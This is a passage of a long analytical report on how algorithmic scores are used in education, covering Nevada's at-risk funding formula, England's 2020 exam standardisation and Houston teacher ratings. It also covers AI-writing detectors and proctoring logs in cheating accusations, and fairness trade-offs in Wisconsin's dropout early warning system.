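Infinite Campus showed Nevada figures that put the score's accuracy at roughly 95%. That would be a real achievement, since predicting that every pupil would graduate on time would be about 81% accurate. But the accuracy varies a lot between pupils. Kratsch acknowledged that the model does better with a 9th-grader who has been in the state since kindergarten than with a 3rd-grader, and does poorly with an 11th-grader who has just arrived in the state. Educate Nevada Now points out that the company's promotional material describes the score as designed for grades 6 to 12, while Nevada also uses it to fund younger children.

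Missing data may be a more ordinary source of error. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride'* covers an evaluation by the Guinn Center, a research group, which found that some principals didn't know what the model's inputs were. Some schools also record behaviour in other software. If a pupil's suspensions are missing from the model's data, the model may underestimate that pupil's risk, and the school may lose funding as a result.

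The State Board asked for an analysis of the score in December 2024. The research organisation WestEd published it in October 2025 as *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025). Pupils labelled at-risk were clearly struggling more than others. For example, 70% of them scored at the lowest level in maths, compared with 32% of other pupils, and 74% came from families that receive certain kinds of public assistance, compared with 34%.

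Tanner and colleagues take this overlap as some evidence that the model finds pupils who need support. This evidence is limited because the model's inputs include test results and economic circumstances. A score based partly on test results will pick out pupils with low results whether or not it predicts graduation well. Their evaluation never compares the scores with who went on to graduate. They conclude that the score targets risk more precisely than poverty measures do, but only by assuming that "Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a student's risk".

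The data were also from 2022–23 and 2023–24, when the model still used race, gender and birth country. Infinite Campus removed all three before the 2024–25 school year, "under political pressure", according to Kratsch. While gender was an input, one principal described a boy and a girl whose records were otherwise identical, but only the boy brought in money. The evaluation found that 24% of boys and 17% of girls had the label, but those figures come from a version of the model the state had stopped using.

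#### Pupils who move in and out of the category

The most troublesome finding for schools was how quickly the group of funded pupils changed. The statewide total fell by only 3.6% in a year, but 47% of the pupils who qualified in the first year no longer did in the second. Of those first-year pupils, 17% had left the state's public schools, 3% had moved to another category of funding, and 27% had lost the label because their scores changed. If Nevada had instead used direct certification, which automatically counts children whose families receive certain kinds of public assistance, 28% would have dropped out of the category, including 12% because their certification changed.

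A risk estimate should change when a pupil's grades or attendance do, so this turnover doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. But each pupil will eventually either graduate on time or not. If the label is a prediction of that outcome, anyone whose label changed had a wrong one in one of the two years. About 17,000 pupils lost the label because of their scores and 19,000 gained it, which makes at least 36,000 wrong labels over two years, or an average of 18,000 a year. That is less than 4% of the 485,000 pupils, so the company's 95% figure could still be correct, but 18,000 is a large number compared with the 63,000 pupils whose labels bring in money.

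The changes cancelled out in some districts but not in others. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had 53,670 funded pupils and lost 49. Washoe County had 5,057 and lost 36% of them, compared with a fall of 7% under direct certification. Such losses make it hard for a district to hire a counsellor, because the pupils may not qualify the following October.

The officials who oversee the formula also had trouble with these figures. The Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records that 43% of pupils who had not been at risk gained the label a year later. The evaluation's 43% is actually the number of newly funded pupils divided by the previous year's at-risk count. The share of pupils not previously at risk who gained the label was closer to 5%.

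The evaluation doesn't establish whether the extra money helps. Its only causal test was of a different policy, the support given to schools with the state's lowest rating. In Clark County, this support raised at-risk pupils' maths scores by an estimated 0.20 standard deviations and their English scores by 0.08. Only the maths result was statistically significant, at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1).

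### The argument over the rule

Supporters of the score argue that money spread too thinly achieves nothing. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the state education department, told Lieberman that no service for a pupil costs as little as $200. If Nevada divided its current at-risk funding among the roughly 143,000 pupils who would qualify through direct certification, each would bring in about $1,400 instead of $3,294. Supporters can also fairly say that family income is a crude measure, because many poor pupils graduate without difficulty and some better-off pupils don't.

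Educate Nevada Now favours direct certification anyway, with funding that grows over time to cover everyone who qualifies. In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (May 2026), it accepts that the model identifies pupils in need, but objects to the cap, the yearly swings, and the loss of money when a pupil improves. The group reports that Clark County's schools lost $36 million in at-risk funding over the past school year.

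Neither side's preferred measure requires an all-or-nothing payment. David Knight, who studies education finance at the University of Washington, suggested reducing the payment gradually as scores rise, so that a small change in one pupil's score wouldn't cost a school $3,000. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) also proposes a sliding scale. It warns that legislators could later use the score as "political cover" for cutting school budgets, though it acknowledges that the state didn't cut total at-risk funding in the first year.

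The model's inputs are public, and districts can see their pupils' scores in real time, but Infinite Campus won't reveal how much each input counts, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. Andrew Feuling, Carson City's superintendent, called the system a "black box" even though his district had gained money from it. His district's budget would depend on the scores whether or not he trusted them.

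Nevada's case differs from Porter's account because the formula is secret. The Corps of Engineers' opponents could redo its calculations, which was much of the reason for having rules. Nevada's officials can still show that they didn't pick the winners themselves, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the formula treated two schools alike.

#### Where the rule stands

In March 2024, less than a year after the fixed fifth became law, the commission voted to remove it and let the State Board decide every two years how many pupils should qualify. In August 2025, consultants from WestEd and another firm warned a State Board subcommittee against relying too much on opaque algorithms, according to the Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025). The subcommittee, which included Feuling, considered several alternatives but took no formal action. That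 November, after hearing about the WestEd evaluation, commission members asked for ways to smooth out the yearly swings and for a simpler index that would approximate the score with fewer inputs.

The fifth was still in the law in May 2026, when the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed it among four possible topics for the single bill the commission may propose. The next regular legislative session is in 2027. By late November 2026, officials were also proposing changes to protect districts with falling enrolment, as Hernandez (2026) reported in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*.

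Nevada's officials seem to have believed in the ranking, since they cited the company's accuracy figures and spoke of reaching the neediest pupils. They also seem to have found the 20% cut-off convenient, since the commission's vote shows that its members didn't regard it as a measure of need. Principals could challenge the rule because they knew the pupils it left out. At one charter school with more than 250 low-income pupils and about a dozen homeless ones, nobody qualified. A principal can embarrass the state with such a case, but she has no way to show that the model made a mistake.

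### England's exam grades in 2020

England's students could challenge their scores much more effectively, because each of them had a teacher's grade to compare with the official one. After the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The education secretary had told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep national results in line with earlier years. Using the teachers' grades would have broken that instruction, since teachers gave an A or A* to about 38% of A-level entries, compared with about 25% in 2019.

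Ofqual therefore standardised the grades with a statistical formula. For each subject at each school, it took the previous few years' results, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam performance, and assigned the resulting grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. In large groups, the grades teachers had proposed had no effect. If nobody at a school had recently achieved an A* in physics, its best physics student was unlikely to get one. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data for the formula, which tended to help private schools.

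On 13 August, students learned their A-level results, and almost 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Four days later, after protests around the country, the government withdrew the standardised grades and let each student keep the teacher's grade or the standardised one, whichever was higher.

Officials had good reason to believe the formula's national totals, because teachers across the country can't all have had unusually able classes, but much less reason to believe that a particular student deserved a B. The formula was also politically useful, first as a guarantee against inflated grades and then as something to blame. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable" on the day they came out, and within two weeks he was blaming a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the mistake was to think the public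 would ever accept such a system.

Ofqual published a long technical report on its method on results day, but this did little to save the method. Students didn't need to understand the report to see that a formula had overruled their teachers, and a university place often depended on the difference between the two grades. Hundreds of thousands of families found this out on the same morning. Pupils in Nevada had no second score to compare with the first, and the losses there appeared in school budgets rather than on individual results slips.

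### Teacher ratings in Houston

Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a value-added score, which estimates a teacher's effect by comparing pupils' test results with the results predicted from their earlier tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its methods secret, and teachers had no other score to compare theirs with. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts, and the teachers' union sued.

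In May 2017, federal judge Stephen Smith ruled that part of the case could go to trial. He rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. But he allowed the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, the right to a fair procedure before a government takes away something they are entitled to, such as continued employment. Without access to the data and code, teachers couldn't find out whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, and even the union's expert had been unable to reproduce them.

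According to the ruling, the district didn't check SAS's calculations. If a teacher found an error, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because that would require rerunning everyone's analysis, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores. Its officials may well have believed that value-added scores identify good teachers on average, but they let individual teachers' scores stand even when those scores might be wrong.

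Smith reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm fairly, it should stop using it for such decisions, and SAS could keep its code secret. The parties settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers while the teachers had no way to verify them.

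## Scores used as evidence of cheating

Universities also rely on software outputs when they accuse students of cheating. The university normally has to say what the student did and how it knows, so these cases leave a record of how much staff inferred from an output. The evidence may come from a detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text, a learning platform's activity logs, or proctoring software, which monitors students through a webcam during online exams.

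### From an output to an accusation

None of these tools observes cheating. Each measures something else, and staff have to fill in the remaining steps:

| Output | What the software measures | What staff still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI-writing score | How closely the wording resembles AI-generated text | AI produced the text, and the rules forbade that use of it |
| Platform log | Requests that a device sent to the website, and when | A person opened the page during the exam to get help with a question |
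| Proctoring flag | Unusual faces, eye movements or sounds | The student was getting forbidden help |

A detector's percentage is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI produced the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. Turnitin, the detector in most of the cases below, reports the share of the text. A score of 40% means the software labelled two-fifths of the text as AI-written, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. According to the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, the software flags text only when its scores reach a 98% confidence threshold. This doesn't mean that only 2% of flagged students are innocent, because that share also depends on how many students used AI. Melbourne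 told its students that it was still seeking details of the tool's error rates.

Even a correct score doesn't show whether the student broke a rule. Australian Catholic University (2023), for example, let students check spelling and grammar with Grammarly but told them to switch off GrammarlyGo, a generative feature in the same program. Detectors are poor at distinguishing between uses of AI. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), commercial detectors often flag both students who had some help from AI and students who had it write the whole draft.

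### How often detectors are wrong

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. *Who Wrote This?* reports an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was from the words before it. AI-generated text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary in a second language.

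Later work shows that detectors can avoid this bias. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors using essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But the researchers work for ETS, which runs the GRE, and they designed the detectors for this one kind of essay, so the result is not evidence that the products universities buy are accurate or unbiased.

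*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. False-positive rates ranged from less than 1% to nearly 100%. Detectors that relied on how predictable the words were did worst, often labelling most of the documents as AI-written. Liang's finding still holds for only some detectors, so a university would need to know whether its own is one of them.

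The strongest commercial detectors now do well on text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one, and found that Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT's release, and both detectors rarely labeled them "AI".

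Both products can also label an essay "mixed", but this label was much less reliable. When the researchers counted "mixed" as AI use and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose sharply when "mixed" counted as AI use. A university that forbids all AI use might well treat "mixed" as evidence of misconduct, even though it produces more false positives. Neither test covered Turnitin.

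### Flags from exam cameras

Proctoring software may flag a student whose face leaves the frame or who keeps looking away from the screen. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software*, examined flags for 357 students in four courses at an American university. The software was more likely to mark Black students and students with darker skin for an instructor's review, especially women with the darkest skin. A higher rate of flags doesn't prove a higher rate of false alarms, which would depend on who had cheated. But face detection has often worked less well on darker skin, which could lead to more flags even if there were no difference in cheating.

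Proctoring software can also miss cheating. In a Dutch experiment, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) had 30 computer science students take a test under Proctorio, a widely used system, and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. Both studies are several years old, and newer software may do better.

A proctoring flag usually comes with a recording, which gives it one advantage as evidence over a detector score or a log. A reviewer can see, for example, that a student's face disappeared when a lamp went out.

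### Dartmouth's medical school

In January 2021, a faculty member at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine reported possible cheating in remote exams. Students took the exams on a device with software that blocked access to study materials, but the school also required them to keep a backup device nearby. Administrators worried that some students had used the backup device to look things up on Canvas, the school's learning management system.

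The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) reports that the school's technology staff searched Canvas logs covering more than 3,000 exams for activity on a course's home page followed by activity on a page related to an exam question. Sean McNamara, Dartmouth's senior director of information security, called the data "very clear" and interpreted the pattern as a person reading and choosing where to go. The search produced 38 possible cases. A committee of faculty and students quickly dropped some because a professor had told students to use Canvas, and in March it accused 17 students.

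But Canvas can record activity when nobody is using it. Students often left dozens of pages open, and The New York Times found from the software's code that these pages could generate activity by themselves. The digital rights group EFF reached the same conclusion and found that many log entries were for material unrelated to the exam. School officials replied that they had discounted automatic activity and hired a legal consulting firm to validate the analysis. However, there were so many exams to search that a method that wrongly flagged only one honest exam in 200 would have produced about 15 false alarms.

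In practice, the students had to disprove the charge. They had less than 48 hours to respond. The committee didn't give them complete logs, the wording of the exam questions, or data on whether Canvas had marked the activity as automatic. In *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy*, an article in the college newspaper The Dartmouth, students said that most of the accused had less than two minutes to speak at their hearings. Some also said that staff had advised them to confess. The dean, Duane Compton, denied this and said the students had received all the data behind the charges.

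The committee dismissed seven cases. One of those students had submitted a cybersecurity expert's analysis showing that the recorded activity was impossible. Other accused students couldn't afford a lawyer, or trusted the school to reach a sensible decision without one. In April, the school punished the remaining ten, nine of whom had pleaded guilty. It expelled three, suspended at least three, and gave others failing grades or marks of unprofessional conduct. Sirey Zhang said he hadn't cheated but had pleaded guilty because he felt he had little choice.

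In June, Compton dropped all the remaining charges and apologised to the students, citing "new information received from our learning management system provider" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2021). The students' transcripts would not mention the case, according to KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students*. Some of the 17 may have cheated, but it was impossible to tell which from the logs.

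Instructure, the company behind Canvas, had already warned customers that its log data might be incomplete and was unsuitable for high-stakes analysis of single users. A user's forum post, *The Problem with the Requests Table* (robotcars, 2018), quoted the warning. Instructure now explicitly tells schools not to use page views to assess academic integrity. EFF (2021) heard from students at other schools across the United States who faced accusations similar to those at Dartmouth.

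### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) told staff in *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* that they could use Turnitin's AI detector score as an initial flag, but not as the only evidence for referring a student. Every referral had to include other evidence, such as invented references.

ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, but wouldn't say how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

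At Australian Catholic University, Turnitin labelled a paramedic student's essay 84% AI-written. The university's integrity officers were asking students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, and he sent dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked for the university's additional evidence, he received a copy of his own essay without Turnitin's highlighting. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate post.

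These students felt they had to prove their innocence, and the requests for their search histories strongly suggest that they did. Broadley said ACU no longer made such requests. She also said it had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the sole evidence, but Bergin found emails and documents indicating that ACU regularly relied on the score alone. Even by Broadley's account, staff were referring students based on a score, which ACU's guidance forbade.

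Some of the accusations were true. About half of the breaches ACU confirmed in 2024 involved AI, and some of these included AI-generated references. But ACU had known of problems with the detector for more than a year before switching it off on 17 March 2025. Australian Catholic University (2025) described the switch-off as a pilot. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had been too slow and said ACU regretted the effect on some students.

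### The reply that a score only opens an inquiry

Turnitin warns customers that its detector can be wrong and that its report should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Universities give a similar defence. In *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne rejects the assumption that high scores automatically lead to allegations. If staff do not rely on the score alone, a wrongly flagged student may face no more than a conversation, and a correct flag may uncover cheating that a marker would have missed.

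Some institutions refuse to accept a detector score as the only evidence in a case. Washington State University (2026) is one of them. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of its hearings about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted nothing else. The rule saved those students from punishment, but instructors still brought the cases, and the students still had to go through a hearing. The university has since cancelled Turnitin's detector.

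An inquiry can also start from the assumption that the score is right. Melbourne's student union, UMSU, published an anonymous student's account of a hearing that lasted about five minutes. The only question was whether the student could think of a reason why their writing "might have come up as AI generated". An honest student who doesn't know how the detector works has no good answer. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

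Dartmouth held an inquiry too, and Compton argued that the number of dismissed cases showed how careful the inquiry had been. But the logs that prompted the inquiry were also the main evidence in it, so the students whose cases were dismissed tended to be those who could bring evidence of their own. This defence is convincing only when the institution itself looks for evidence that doesn't come from the tool.

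### Who has to prove what

According to the *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, the university must prove that the student did what it alleges, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. The standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning the university must show that misconduct is more likely than not.

Universities don't always apply this rule. In a case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, and the university called the student to a viva, an oral examination on the work. It then gave the work zero, partly because the student "had not shown that they had written the work themselves". The student objected that they had forgotten some of the work because so much time had passed. The OIA upheld the complaint.

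Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* covers another successful complaint, by an autistic student who had received a zero. The OIA found that the university hadn't properly considered the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The OIA receives few complaints about AI, though it suspects that students given light penalties are less likely to complain.

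A New York court dealt with a similar case in January 2026. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, neither of which had flagged the essay. Adelphi's academic integrity officer notified him that he was responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and later rejected his appeal. The professor, who had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, wrote to Newby that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

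Adelphi argued that the professor had relied on his experience and the essay's content as well as on a "reliable, accurate" tool, Newsday reported. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored the results he submitted from other detectors, and let the same officer decide both the case and the appeal. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. Newby's results weren't obviously better evidence than Turnitin's, but students have few ways to prove they didn't use AI.

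In the most recent ruling, on 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a university's decision to dismiss a master's student over his law thesis, according to Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. The student had argued that AI detectors are too unreliable to prove misconduct. The court replied that this didn't affect the other evidence, because an expert had found that the thesis cited court rulings that didn't exist. He also sought compensation, which required him to prove that the university had acted wrongly and caused him harm. Both sides can check whether a cited ruling exists, but they can't check a detector score in the same way, and the expert's finding would have stood even if nobody had run a detector.

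*SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that several South African universities have dropped detectors and that others no longer treat the scores as conclusive. The alternatives to detectors also need care. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found a growing reliance on students' declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. A viva can provide independent evidence if it takes place while the student still remembers the work. An admission may not be independent if the student believes that the software has already settled the matter, as the nine guilty pleas at Dartmouth suggest.

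## When errors fall unequally, tested on Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Some AI detectors wrongly flag non-native speakers far more often than other writers, and few people would call that fair. Dropout predictions are harder to judge because the groups being compared often graduate at different rates, so a tool can treat them equally by one reasonable standard and very unequally by another. In 2023, journalists and academics published findings about the same early warning system in Wisconsin and seemed to disagree about which students it treated unfairly. The journalists reported that it raised too many false alarms about Black students, while the academics found that it might put White students first in line for help.

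### Three standards of fairness

Suppose a school wants to know whether a tool that flags likely non-graduates is fair to two groups of students. It could apply any of these standards:

- Equal calibration: a given score or label goes with the same chance of graduating in both groups.
- Equal false-positive rates: among students who graduate, the tool flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false-negative rates: among students who don't graduate, the tool misses the same share of each group.

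Equal calibration matters most to teachers because it lets them interpret a flag the same way for every student. Students have more reason to care about equal error rates, which give all future graduates the same chance of avoiding a flag.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 2,700 students each, and the tool is equally calibrated for both. In each group, 70% of flagged students and 97% of unflagged students graduate. But the overall graduation rate is 75% in group A and 94% in group B.

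These figures determine what share of each group the tool flags. If that share is f, the group's graduation rate is 0.70f + 0.97(1 − f). The tool must therefore flag about 81% of a group whose graduation rate is 75%, and about 11% of a group whose rate is 94%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, graduates | 1,540 | 210 |
| Flagged, doesn't graduate | 660 | 90 |
| Not flagged, graduates | 485 | 2,328 |
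| Not flagged, doesn't graduate | 15 | 72 |
| Share flagged | 81% | 11% |
| False-positive rate | 76% | 8% |
| False-negative rate | 2% | 44% |

Students who go on to graduate are about nine times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. But the tool misses 44% of the non-graduates in group B and almost none in group A.

If schools keep flagged students out of advanced courses, the stronger complaint belongs to the 1,540 students in group A who were flagged but would have graduated anyway. But if schools use flags to offer tutoring, the 72 students in group B who needed help and weren't flagged have the stronger complaint.

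The school could equalise the false-positive rates by cancelling flags in group A at random until only 8% of its graduates had one. The tool would then miss 603 of the group's 675 non-graduates instead of 15. A student without a flag would have a 25% risk of not graduating in group A and a 3% risk in group B, so teachers could no longer interpret the absence of a flag the same way in both groups. A tool with finer scores would let the school cancel the flags of the lowest-risk students first and miss fewer non-graduates, but the conflict would remain.

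### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict in one formula. If p is the share of a group that doesn't graduate, then

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

Precision is 0.30 in both groups of the invented case, because 30% of flagged students don't graduate. For group A, the formula gives 0.25/0.75 × 0.70/0.30 × 0.98, or 76%. For group B, it gives 0.06/0.94 × 0.70/0.30 × 0.56, or 8%. If two groups have the same precision but different values of p, at least one of the error rates has to differ as well, unless the tool's flags are never wrong. (Equal precision and equal calibration can come apart when a tool gives many different scores, but equal calibration guarantees equal precision when there are only two labels.)

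Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings were bound to produce unequal error rates.

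Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of the outcome. If the conditions hold approximately, the score must predict almost perfectly or the groups must have almost the same rate.

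The proof covers human judgement as well as software, so a counsellor who estimated every student's risk herself would face the same conflict. Removing students' group membership from the tool's inputs doesn't resolve the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues already assumed that the scoring rule didn't use it.

These results don't justify every gap. More accurate predictions can make the gaps smaller, and a badly built tool can fail all the standards at once.

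### How Wisconsin's system worked

The graduation rates in the invented case are close to those of Black and White students in Wisconsin in 2019–20. The 70% and 97% figures are close to the graduation rates of students the state labelled high and low risk, respectively. But the state's labels didn't mean the same thing for both groups, so the case isn't an estimate for Wisconsin.

In 2011, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to give directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut state funding for public schools by nearly $800 million, according to The Markup. The department looked for a cheaper way to close the graduation gap, and in 2012 it began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS).

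*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the system. Every year, the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The models used more than 40 inputs. Some described the student, such as race, gender, disability, family income, attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores. Others described the student's classmates, such as their average scores and the percentage who were not White.

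Schools had little chance of learning that race was an input. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, listed attendance, suspensions, moves and test results, along with "a combination of student demographic attributes". The Markup found that the department's guide to using the predictions didn't mention race, gender or family income as inputs.

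The department gave each student a score from 0 to 100, which it described as the likelihood of graduating within four years of starting high school. It then added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and compared the resulting range with a threshold of 78.5. With a 3-point margin, a score of 75 meant high risk because the whole range, 72 to 78, was below the threshold. A score of 77 meant moderate risk because the range, 74 to 80, included the threshold, and a score of 82 meant low risk because the whole range was above it. The department could therefore label a student high risk while predicting a 75% chance of graduating.

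About 11% of students received the high-risk label each year, and 6% received the moderate-risk label. The department chose the threshold partly to get a suitable number of students in each category, though schools could set their own. It left the score blank when it had too little data, and warned schools that a blank didn't mean a student was safe. Because the state held no exams in 2020 during the pandemic, the department based eighth-graders' 2020–21 scores on tests they had taken in sixth grade.

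The main users were high-school counsellors, who used the predictions to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. Between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of districts opened the dashboard at least once a year, and districts that were larger, poorer or had lower graduation rates used it more. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that replied said they used the predictions. These figures are compatible, because a district can open a dashboard without acting on it, and most of the state's 400 or more districts didn't reply.

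The department told schools to treat a score as a starting point for inquiry and to combine it with more recent local information. But staff had little training in this. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" Sara Croney, the superintendent of Maple School District, told The Markup. In Racine, middle schools once used the predictions to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A false positive there could harm a student much more than an unneeded meeting with a counsellor would.

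### Most high-risk students graduated

The Markup found that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues examined four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 students, and found a slightly lower error rate. Just under 70% of students labeled high-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk.

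The department had accepted this kind of error when it designed the system. Todd Feathers, who reported the story for The Markup, explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) that officials were willing to label many future graduates high risk to catch most of the students who would drop out. With a threshold of 78.5, a large share of the students labeled high risk would have graduated even if every score had been accurate.

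The label was still very informative, because a high-risk student was about ten times as likely as a low-risk student to graduate late or not at all. But a counsellor who saw only the word "high" beside a name could easily have taken it as a prediction of failure.

The Markup also reported that false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for White students. The figure came from an internal analysis that the department carried out in 2021. The department was still publishing the scores when the article appeared two years later.

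### White students' scores were too low by more

Perdomo and colleagues found that the system ranked students fairly well. Given a random graduate and a random non-graduate, it scored the graduate higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the scores understated students' chances of graduating, and more so for White students than for others.

White students with a score of about 35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-White students with a score of about 60. The department had told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students who had graduated 60% of the time. The scores therefore underestimated both groups' chances of graduating, but the system was more accurate for non-White students in the sense that their scores were closer to their actual graduation rate.

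More accurate scores could put non-White students at a disadvantage. If a counsellor starts with the lowest scores, she will reach a White student with a score of 35 before a non-White student with a score of 60, although both have an 80% chance of graduating. She would also reach students without disabilities and students from better-off families before others with the same real risk.

Perdomo and colleagues don't claim this happened in practice, and there are reasons to think the effect was limited. Both students would be labelled high risk, so the order matters only if the counsellor goes by the score or runs out of time. The researchers also pooled students from the whole state, while a counsellor chooses among students at one school. Because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated, many of the White and non-White students in the comparison would never have competed for the same counsellor's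 time.

### How both findings can be true

The 42-point gap could be in the share of high-risk labels that were wrong or in the false-positive rate, which is the share of graduates who were labeled high risk. The Markup's summary seems to describe the share of wrong labels, but that is hard to reconcile with the calibration results. At any given score, non-White students were less likely to graduate than White students, so a high-risk label should have been right more often for them.

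A 42-point gap is much more plausible as a difference in false-positive rates. Because Black students in Wisconsin graduate less often, more of them resemble earlier students who didn't graduate. The system therefore flags more of them, including many who go on to graduate. The invented case has a 68-point gap in false-positive rates even though its flags mean the same thing in both groups.

So the system could flag far more of the Black students who would graduate, and still give White students lower scores than their real risk justified. (The match isn't exact, because Perdomo and colleagues compared White students with all others, including Asian students, while the 42 points compare White and Black students only.)

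Correcting the scores would probably have widened the gap in false-positive rates. Suppose the department had raised White students' scores until a 60 meant the same for everyone, and had still labeled 11% of students high risk. The scores would have been a fairer guide to who needed help, but some of the high-risk labels would have moved from White students to non-White students, including some who were going to graduate.

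The department would have had to decide which error did more harm, and that depended on how schools used the label. The false-positive rate mattered most in Racine's separate classrooms, while calibration mattered more in a school that offered tutoring to students in order of risk.

### Whether the label helped anyone graduate

If the system worked as the department intended, a high-risk label should have made a student more likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just on either side of the line between labels. For example, with a margin of error of 3 points, a student who scored 75.4 was labeled high risk and one who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate risk. Students this close to the line are nearly identical on average, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label.

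The comparison covered 1,888 students within one point of the line, in districts that used the dashboard. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The estimated effect of the moderate label, compared with the low one, was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 7.

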